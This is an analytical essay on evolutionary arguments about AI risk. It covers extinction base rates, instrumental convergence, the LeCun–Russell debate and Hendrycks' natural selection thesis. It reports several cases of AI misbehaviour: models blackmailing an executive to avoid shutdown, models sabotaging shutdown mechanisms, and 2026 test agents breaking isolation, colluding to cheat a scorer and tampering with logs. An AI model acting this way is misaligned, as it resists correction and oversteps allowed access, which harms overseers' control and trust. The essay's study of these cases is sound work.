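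The same approach shows when the worst case matters. Suppose that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 50%, and that the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A measure that would certainly prevent it is worth between 10 and 500 units. If the measure costs 1 unit, even the most optimistic expert should support it. If it costs 100 units, only experts who put the chance above 10% have reason to. Müller and colleagues therefore need their worst-case rule to justify expensive measures, where the rule is most open to dispute, but not to justify cheap safety tests.

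Pessimists are sometimes right. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per space shuttle launch, while many of its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The crew died on two of the 135 shuttle missions. But the engineers deserved more trust because they knew the machine, not simply because they were pessimistic.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, agree with Müller and colleagues that evolvable AI is a distinct kind of risk, but argue that a warning is hard to enforce unless regulators can tell which systems it covers. They propose checking each system for five properties:

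1. It can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variants, such as fine-tuning or rewriting its own instructions.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, profit or success in evading shutdown.
5. It can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

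The second, third and fourth are close to Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records, like a breeder's pedigrees, and would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to specify shutdown tests in advance and pass them before release.

Rana and Singh's proposal is more practical than a worst-case rule because an inspector can check whether a system is able to rent a computer without permission, but nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe in the same way. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* describes a similar difficulty with the probability that an AI is sentient, where a threshold is little help if nobody knows which side of it a system is on. Rana and Singh's proposal is still unfinished, because they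 don't specify how much of each property, or which combination, should trigger the controls.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

Nature's safety record is most informative about the natural risk of human extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the time that people have already survived to set an upper limit on that risk. The estimate covers asteroids, volcanoes and every other natural danger, including any that nobody has thought of.

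The calculation runs the ruin formula backwards. If the yearly risk of extinction is a small constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is very nearly:

probability of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. To find the yearly risk that would have given people only a 10% chance of lasting that long, one solves:

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1

μ = 2.303 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000

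If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving this long. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the upper limit on the yearly risk from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

These figures mean that survival was about ten times as likely if the yearly risk was close to zero as it was if the risk was 1 in 87,000. That is a likelihood ratio of 10, not a 90% chance that the risk is below 1 in 87,000. Someone who started out certain that nature was extremely dangerous would need more evidence, but few people have reason to be so certain. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1% per century, so a 1% risk of extinction from AI this century would be roughly ten times that limit.

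The calculation assumes that natural risks have not increased, but air travel, for example, may have raised the risk from natural diseases. The record also contains almost no evidence about dangers that people have only recently created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure would put the risk that year at 1 in 3,000, far above the calculated limit on natural risk. They say that people should also be cautious about dismissing risks from artificial general intelligence, but their calculation does not estimate those risks.

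### Only survivors can look back

Only a species that has survived can study its own history. If a species always needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of survival in their species' past, however dangerous their planet was. That record would therefore not be evidence of safety. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only outcomes that allow them to exist.

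Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the effect is small if science could also have developed early. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year and a species needs a million years, on average, to become capable of science, nearly all such species die out first. The few that succeed usually do so within a few thousand years, because a species is very unlikely to survive much longer than that. Scientists on very dangerous planets would therefore tend to find that their species has a short history, and a history of 200,000 years would still suggest that a planet is fairly safe. When science depends on a single chance event, correcting for the bias raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to no more than about 1 in 53,000.

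The correction becomes large if science almost never develops early. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, only the last 5,000 years would be evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied a good deal.

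They also checked other species, which people can study even if those species went extinct. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the highest extinction rate they cite for a typical mammal is below two extinctions per million species-years. Both are consistent with a low natural extinction risk.

Taleb and colleagues rely on a much longer record, the three billion years or more in which life has survived natural variation, and add that "otherwise we would not be here". That remark comes close to the objection that intelligent life may well need billions of years to evolve, so any observers would probably find a long history behind them even if the natural risk were high. The record also includes mass extinctions, and new organisms may have helped cause some of them. The case for a low natural risk is therefore stronger for our own species than for life as a whole.

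### Colliders and cosmic rays

Nature's record can sometimes provide evidence that a new machine is safe. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been hitting the Earth with similar or greater energy for billions of years. In a review that year, scientists working for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire experimental programmes.

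This is a strong argument because the same physical process occurs in both cases, but the match is imperfect. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so the products of the collision usually fly off at great speed. The collider smashes together particles travelling in opposite directions, so some products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast products. If cosmic rays could create dangerous black holes, some of these stars should have disappeared long ago.

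Looking at other stars also helps with the selection effect, because people would still be here to notice if those stars had been destroyed. It doesn't help with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and leave nobody to see it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed that case in 2005 using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed when the universe was already about nine billion years old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate that a collapse would happen less than once in a billion years.

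There is no known equivalent of cosmic rays for advanced AI. Nature has produced intelligent animals, but as far as anyone knows it has never produced a mind that can copy itself between computers in seconds, or one that exceeds people at most intellectual work. The long survival of humanity, or of life, is therefore no reassurance about AI. The lack of a precedent doesn't show that AI is dangerous either, because many new things turn out to be harmless.

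AI's own safety record is too short to replace nature's as evidence. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 21%, by the same standard that puts the yearly risk of natural extinction below 1 in 87,000. Even that would hold only if the systems in use at the end of the ten years were no more dangerous than those at the beginning.

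## AI that never evolved

Advanced AI has no long safety record, but some scientists find it reassuring that AI has no evolutionary past. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the best-known argument of this kind in Scientific American in 2019. In outline, it runs:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals have drives to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured those drives.
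3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems have no such drives.
5. So AI will not try to take control from people of its own accord.

Zador and LeCun still expected serious harm from AI, for example through new weapons and lost jobs, but they thought machines would remain under human command. Hendrycks disputes the third step because he thinks selection will act on AI. The argument has a gap even if that step is true.

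### Intelligence and dominance

Zador and LeCun support the first step with the example of elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, and among people the most powerful are rarely the most intelligent.

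These examples show that an intelligent animal need not care about rank. But animals can also harm others for reasons unrelated to rank. Elephants raid a farmer's maize because they are hungry, and the farmer loses the crop whether or not they want to dominate anyone. Similarly, an AI without an evolved drive for dominance lacks one possible reason to take control, but the fifth step follows only if it has no other reasons to do so.

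Heylighen gives the argument a deeper biological basis. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so selection gave organisms internal mechanisms that steer them away from harm, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. An AI system doesn't maintain itself. If the power fails, it stops, and technicians restore the supply. Heylighen adds that developers and customers select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive systems that flatter their users. Heylighen considers this flattery a more realistic danger than rebellion, because chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users.

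*Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* (Dupré) reports later tweets in which LeCun wrote that evolution had given humans drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants would simply have built-in drives to submit. He also pointed out that political and business leaders often manage people smarter than themselves. Some readers accused him of repeating pseudoscience that people had used to justify slavery. LeCun replied that the existence of hierarchies doesn't make any particular hierarchy natural or preordained. His critics had mistaken a claim about how people behave for a claim about how society should be.

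The tweets also changed the argument. In 2019, AI was supposed to be safe because it lacked something, so developers didn't have to do anything to make it safe. The tweets instead rely on a built-in drive to submit, which makes people safe only if developers know how to build it.

### The coffee robot

The best-known reply is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) lists the tendencies they expected in a goal-directed AI: to avoid being switched off, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Omohundro called these "drives", by which he meant tendencies, not feelings. The reasoning is part of the basic case for AI risk and doesn't rely on evolution. An agent that can foresee being switched off has a reason to prevent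 it, because being switched off would make almost any goal harder to achieve.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this point to LeCun on Facebook soon after the 2019 article appeared. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but it has a button that would disable that person first.

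Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 5%. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it presses the button, its score is 1. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even if the chance of being switched off were one in a million. Russell's robot can reach this result without hatred or a survival instinct.

LeCun answered that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to add more safeguards later. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing power. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they fight back. He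 compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. The answer is correct, but many others are more natural.

LeCun is right that a safeguard can fix the example. If the robot loses 1 point for disabling a person, doing so brings its score down to 0, and it does better to leave the person alone. But if the robot can also lock the room that contains its off switch, it scores 1 again, because locking the room harms nobody and so carries no penalty. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

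Designers could add a penalty for locking doors, and then for whatever the robot tries next. The two sides disagree about whether designers can find the important loopholes before a machine becomes powerful enough to do great damage through one they missed. Both sides cited Facebook, where LeCun worked. The company once chose what to show people based on what they would click on, and later dropped that objective because of its side effects. LeCun took this as evidence that people notice and correct bad objectives, while Russell took it as evidence that competent people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, but Facebook's software couldn't resist the correction, so we can learn little from the case about a system that could.

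Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, moderated the exchange. He concluded that the disagreement came down to whether people can give machines the right values, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. He also worried that even if good safeguards existed, someone might release an AI without them.

By that stage evolution hardly came up in the discussion. LeCun and Zador were now relying on designers to add safeguards and on other machines to step in if those failed, rather than on the absence of a drive.

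### When an agent pursues a means

Like Thorstad, other critics distinguish between whether an action would help an agent and whether the agent will take it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that a person sent for coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. That is true, but people have many goals besides getting coffee, while Russell's robot has only that one. People also take modest steps toward a goal without being told to, such as bringing money and checking that the café is open.

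In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (Human Progress), Boudry points out that a chess program can't deliver checkmate if someone unplugs it, yet no chess program has ever resisted being unplugged. Its goal exists only within the game, and it has no representation of the plug. Boudry thinks developers should keep the goals of more capable systems similarly limited. Such a system would pursue its task only while running, accept new instructions at any time, and lose its whole reward if it resisted shutdown. In a discussion with readers, he added the example of a drone that finds its target and blows itself up, which shows that even a capable agent in the physical world need not aim to survive.

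These examples suggest that instrumental convergence applies only when an agent can foresee its own shutdown, has a goal that depends on what happens afterwards, and has some way to interfere. A chess program meets none of these conditions, while the coffee robot meets all three, but only until it delivers the coffee.

One of Boudry's readers at Human Progress replied with a theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, who proved that in many simplified environments, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep one's options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome and staying on leaves nine others within reach. If a goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, staying on is best for nine goals out of ten. But developers don't pick goals at random, and could choose one that ranks shutdown highest. The theorem shows that safe goals are rare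 among all possible goals, which is a reason for developers to choose carefully but not evidence that they will fail to.

Heylighen objects that an agent devoted to one goal could never work out how to achieve it. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, so an AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, including termites and sunspots, would never finish listing them. This rules out an agent that considers every possibility, but chess programs beat the best human players without examining most of those games, and an off switch is a much more obvious obstacle than a termite.

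Estep makes a different objection, that today's language models have no single final goal to protect. They serve millions of users at once, with goals that come and go. Estep doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the companies that own the models already protect them from interference, improve them and buy them more computing power. People could hand over control step by step for business reasons, without any AI having sought it.

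The conditions on instrumental convergence also matter less as AI becomes more useful. Customers want agents that carry out long tasks and get around obstacles without asking for help. These agents have to plan more broadly than a chess program does, and the obstacles they meet are sometimes rules or people.

### Learning from evolved authors

Language models could also pick up evolved behaviour indirectly. They learn by predicting text written by humans, who are evolved beings with a strong interest in survival.

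Heylighen thinks language models are safer because they learn from what people write. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably choose something like "wrong", because that is what people usually write. For the same reason, a model asked to plan a paperclip factory won't propose human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen thinks the texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft. But people have written crime novels, military histories and court reports, from which a model could learn how people behave when someone threatens them.

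In one of Anthropic's experiments, its model Claude managed email for a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and found evidence that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* gives a blackmail rate of 96%.

Boudry argues that Claude was continuing a story. The researchers had supplied a secret, a deadline and sympathetic colleagues who were upset about the shutdown, so blackmail was the obvious next scene. This explanation is supported by Anthropic's observation that Claude was slightly more likely to resort to blackmail when the researchers had given it a name such as Alex. The company suspected that a fictional name made the model act like a character in a drama.

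A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, disputes this reading. Before writing its own threat, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 described the "imminent threat of termination" and weighed the risks of acting unethically, in reasoning it had been told was private. If a human blackmailer had written that, a court would call it intent. But a novelist might also write private reasoning for a character, so the reasoning doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

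Claude Opus 4 showed the same concern for its survival even when the researchers assured it that its replacement would share its goals. A robot that wanted to survive only so that it could fetch the coffee would have no reason to object to such a replacement, since the coffee would still be fetched. Claude's behaviour therefore looks more like an imitation of the human fear of death than a calculation that it must survive to achieve its goals.

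Experiments by the nonprofit Palisade Research suggest otherwise. In more than 100,000 trials, the group gave thirteen language models simple tasks and warned them that they were about to be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, in one case 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The tasks involved no affair or villain, so the sabotage can't be explained by a dramatic plot, but it can be explained by the unfinished task, as with the coffee robot.

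When a reader raised these experiments at Human Progress, Boudry answered that the same models complied when the researchers changed the wording, and that a real desire to survive wouldn't be so fragile. The reader accepted that the models have no stable drive, but disputed Boudry's claim that they are indifferent to shutdown. Boudry granted that an AI can do great harm without wanting to, and advised against giving today's agents access to email or bank accounts. He thinks taking over the world is different because it would need long-term planning and aims that stay the same across situations.

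A model that blackmails someone does much the same harm whether it is acting out a story or pursuing an aim, but the difference matters for predicting what it will do. If it is acting out a story, the behaviour should change with the framing, and better training data might largely remove it. If it has a stable aim, the behaviour would probably reappear in situations the developers hadn't tested.

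### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in isolation. They began to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. In August, METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test scored them (see also noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it, even trying to tamper with logs. At least one agent, quoted in the full report, judged the attack malicious and refused to join.

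In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The researchers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

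The incidents count heavily against the view that AI is not dangerous if it has no drive to survive or dominate. These systems had no evolutionary past, and the investigators did not find that they were mainly pursuing either goal. They broke into other people's computers because doing so seemed to help with a test. Nobody lost control of anything as large as a country or a power grid, so the fifth step of Zador and LeCun's argument could still be true, but the absence of a drive can no longer be the reason for believing it.

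The findings give just as little support to the claim that AI wants power. The agents took access that nobody had given them, which is a kind of power, but mostly used it to find out about their score. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton sees the Hugging Face attack as an example of systems that mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. That fits the findings well. Hinton also expects a much more intelligent AI to often take control from people because that is how to get things done. The attack makes this somewhat more plausible, but an agent that breaks rules to pass a test might still stop well short of taking control.

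Later events have weakened some of the earlier replies. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that only foolish designers would leave out the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that it builds into its released products, as is normal in such tests, and someone had set up the connection wrongly. Bengio's worry about human error fits this case better than LeCun's scenario of brilliant engineers who forget the safeguards.

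Boudry's distinction between stories and plans is also harder to apply here. He had said that the blackmail experiment involved nothing beyond producing text. Several days of coordinated work is much closer to planning, though its aim was narrow and mattered only within the test. The evidence about motives is limited too, because investigators had to infer them largely from the agents' own records, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

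### Instincts by design

If AI doesn't inherit drives from evolution, developers might choose which ones to copy. LeCun proposes "objective-driven AI", which could act only to complete the goals people set, within built-in limits. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as saying these limits would be equivalent to instincts in animals. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy. There would also be many simple rules, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the example of not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

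Submission is harder to define than a rule about knives, which is fairly easy to check. A perfectly submissive AI would obey a criminal, and it couldn't submit to two people who gave it opposite orders. LeCun expects such systems to be safe by construction and, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, compares the problem to making aircraft safe. Engineers made aircraft very safe, but they learned a great deal from crashes, and LeCun had reminded Russell that early jetliners lost their wings. Learning from crashes works only if people survive the mistakes and can correct them.

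Hinton thinks submission is the wrong aim, because a much more intelligent system would find a way around it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his reason, which is that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton also gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people hadn't meant that, but it would also have to care what they meant.

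Maternal care is a case of a powerful animal serving a helpless one, sometimes at the risk of its own life, but it usually extends only to the mother's own young. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of giving birth and then butts other lambs away. Evolutionary biologists explain this by inclusive fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Half of a lamb's genes come from its mother, so feeding it helps to spread her own genes, while feeding another ewe's lamb usually doesn't.

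Care also has limits within the family, as the biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974. Suppose that another month of milk would raise a calf's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but leave its mother with 0.15 fewer surviving calves in future. She is equally related to all her calves, so selection favours mothers that wean this one. The calf shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so for the calf the loss counts as 0.075, and selection favours calves that demand more milk. Mothers and young therefore come into conflict even though their interests largely overlap. Some mothers abandon offspring when they can't raise them all. Giant pandas in the wild usually raise only one of a pair of twins.

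People are not an AI's offspring, so nothing in this biology would lead an AI to care for them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?* similarly argues that humans didn't evolve to be good to less intelligent creatures by default. This doesn't rule out Hinton's proposal, because developers wouldn't have to follow natural selection. They could try to train an AI to care for people who are unrelated to it and will never grow up. But the example of mothers then shows only that such care can exist, and gives little guidance on how to produce it. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he didn't know how to do it technically.

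Animals also show how care can go to the wrong target. Shepherds sometimes get a ewe to adopt an orphan by dressing it in the skin of her dead lamb. She accepts the orphan because it smells like her own lamb, and smell is normally a reliable sign. An AI trained to respond to signs that people are happy might likewise be satisfied with those signs even when people aren't happy. A baby also has only limited control over its mother. Its crying can get her out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. People with an AI mother might be safe and well looked after but have little control over their lives.

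Hinton's argument that the instinct would last relies on instrumental convergence, specifically the tendency to protect one's goals. In 2025 he said that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. By October 2026 he was less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive in a system able to rewrite its own code. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep that care, but it could still damage it by mistake while changing something else. If the instinct were badly designed, it would also be hard to correct, because the AI would have a reason to resist the change.

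## Will natural selection produce selfish AI?

Zador and LeCun found it reassuring that AI had never been through natural selection. Even if they are right about the past, selection could act on AI in the future and wear away any caring instincts that developers manage to build in, as Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers were still debating his argument in 2026.

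### Selection by competition

The argument is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries may make selection the main influence on what AI is like. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not motives. A cuckoo is selfish because it spreads its own genes at another bird's expense, whether or not it means any harm. In the same sense, an AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person.

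AI systems seem to meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. They vary, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. Later versions resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse successful designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. And some versions spread more than others, partly because they are cheaper or more accurate. But selection can also favour traits that no customer asked for. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and an AI that runs a company's payroll is harder to switch off than one that does nothing important.

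Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, while others only tell theirs not to get caught. The less scrupulous agents have more options. Suppose use of these agents grows by 12% a month, and use of the law-abiding agents by 10%. If both start with equal use, the less scrupulous agents account for 59% of the total after 20 months and 86% after 100, even if nobody intended this. But if fines cut the less scrupulous agents' growth to 9%, the law-abiding agents eventually dominate instead.

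Hendrycks cites the history of chess programs as evidence that competition already outweighs safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that its makers could inspect. Its successors taught themselves to play and play far better, but nobody can inspect their reasoning in the same way. Developers gave up transparency for performance. That is a loss for safety, but being opaque does not make a program selfish.

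Animals sometimes help each other, so selection might also produce helpful AI. Hendrycks doubts it, because the usual causes of altruism would not make AI altruistic towards people. Animals help relatives because they share genes, as a ewe and her lamb do, but people and AI systems share no ancestry. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and a far more capable AI might need us as little as we need ravens. Competition between groups can make their members loyal, but chimpanzees that cooperate within a troop are vicious towards other troops, and AI systems could form groups without us. The list leaves out selective breeding, which is how people made dogs friendly to them.

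### Darwinian spaces

Car designs, languages and musical genres also meet Lewontin's conditions, as Hendrycks notes, but pose no such threat because they are not agents. In their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that agency is not the only important difference. The conditions are a bare minimum for natural selection, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways.

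They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which every evolving population has a position. Each dimension stands for one feature of how the population evolves, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, or how much success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than on luck. Wild animal populations lie near the corner where evolution is most fully Darwinian. Most computer viruses lie some way from it because, although some spread better than others, their copies are identical, so selection has no new variation to act on.

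AI development is very different from the evolution of animals and plants in several ways, including the source of variation. In animals and plants, new variants arise largely from copying errors, which after repair affect at most about one letter of DNA in ten billion. These errors happen whether or not they would be useful, and most of the resulting changes are small. AI engineers make changes because they expect them to help, and they can replace an entire design at once.

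Another difference is the transfer of traits between lineages. A lion inherits genes only from its parents, so its family history looks like a branching tree. An AI company can adopt a rival's published method within weeks, so traits also pass between branches. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. It may not make the outcome any safer, though. Bacteria also pass genes between unrelated lineages, and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might similarly work out what it needed to survive, then find and add the code.

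They consider foresight in selection the most important direction. Developers choose which models to release and can reject one because of what they expect it to do, whereas nobody decides which variants should spread in the wild.

| Feature | Wild lions | Pedigree dogs | AI models today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | The same, but breeders plan the matings | Mostly planned changes, with some trial and error |
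| Transfer between lineages | Very rare | Only when breeders cross two breeds | Common |
| Who chooses what spreads | Nobody | Breeders and buyers | Developers, customers and regulators |

### Dogs and their breeders

Domestication is evolution in which people control which individuals reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most choose their own mates. A population that escapes this control goes feral, and selection no longer follows human choices.

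Dog owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it, so over many generations most breeds became gentler. All of Lewontin's conditions held, but because people chose which dogs bred, selection did not produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think current AI is in a similar position. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing and reproducing on its own, and they had reasons to avoid a model that was deceitful or hungry for power.

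The two philosophers therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through the argument. His claim that selection acts on AI uses a broad meaning that includes breeding. His prediction that AI will be selfish relies on a narrower one, because the examples used to support it, lions and cuckoos, evolved without breeders.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, arguing that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This reply has some force, since a breeder who can stay in business only by selling fierce dogs will probably breed fierce dogs. But it works only if the market rewards the dangerous trait, which has to be shown with evidence about markets rather than animal behavior.

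Boudry and Friederich warn against treating "domesticated" as another word for "safe". Domestication means that humans control reproduction, whatever traits they want. People bred some dogs for fighting, and the American Bully XL can be a danger even to its owner. If an army based each new generation of AI weapons on the most lethal of the previous one, those weapons would also be fully domesticated.

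A dog also can't study its breeder's plans, but an AI that understood how people were choosing between models might hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it is less reassuring if training produces some selfishness by another route, because the AI could then hide it and keep people from removing it. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument doesn't rule out a catastrophe of this kind, and claim only that natural selection would not be the cause.

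### Aircraft and reactors

Competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would push reactor builders to neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

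Hendrycks cites aviation too, but as an argument for regulation. American regulators approve each aircraft design before it enters service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in about 20 years. This example suggests that the two sides hardly disagree. Competition can favour safety when customers or governments punish companies for unsafe products, but it is unclear whether they will do so for AI.

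AI may be harder to make safe than reactors or aircraft. Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could fail in too many ways to list. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than anyone understands a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because breeders sometimes got traits they hadn't looked for. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps. Nobody had checked closely enough for a natural poison in it, and the government withdrew the potato three years later because it contained too much.

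Unlike an unsafe aircraft, an advanced AI might behave well during testing and then act differently once deployed, or copy itself after regulators order it shut down. Both differences became central to the debate when biologists joined it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. The difference is close to that between domesticated and feral animals. But they think domestication offers much less protection with AI than it did with animals.

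Some argue that AI may be harder to control than domesticated species because developers select it for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what allowed people to control animals in the first place. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait made the cow or the maize better at escaping. Shepherds did breed collies for intelligence, but no collie came close to outwitting people in general. According to a caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, selection for cognitive capacity "may erode control and weaken the alignment".

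Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, responds with the example of chess computers. For decades programmers have selected them for ability, and they now easily beat every human player, but they are no harder to control than before. This supports Zador and LeCun's point that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, but it doesn't fully answer the biologists, who worry about ability as well as desire. An agent that writes software might be able to deceive its owner or copy itself to another computer, which a chess program can't do however well it plays.

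The biologists also argue that an AI could be dangerous well before it is smarter than people. Rabies is a simple virus with no mind, yet it changes the behaviour of the animals it infects in ways that help it spread. An AI that copied itself efficiently would need computers and electricity that people also need, so it could do serious harm just by multiplying.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model. The company may have selected it for obedience, but a social media platform may then choose versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may choose versions that are good at hacking.

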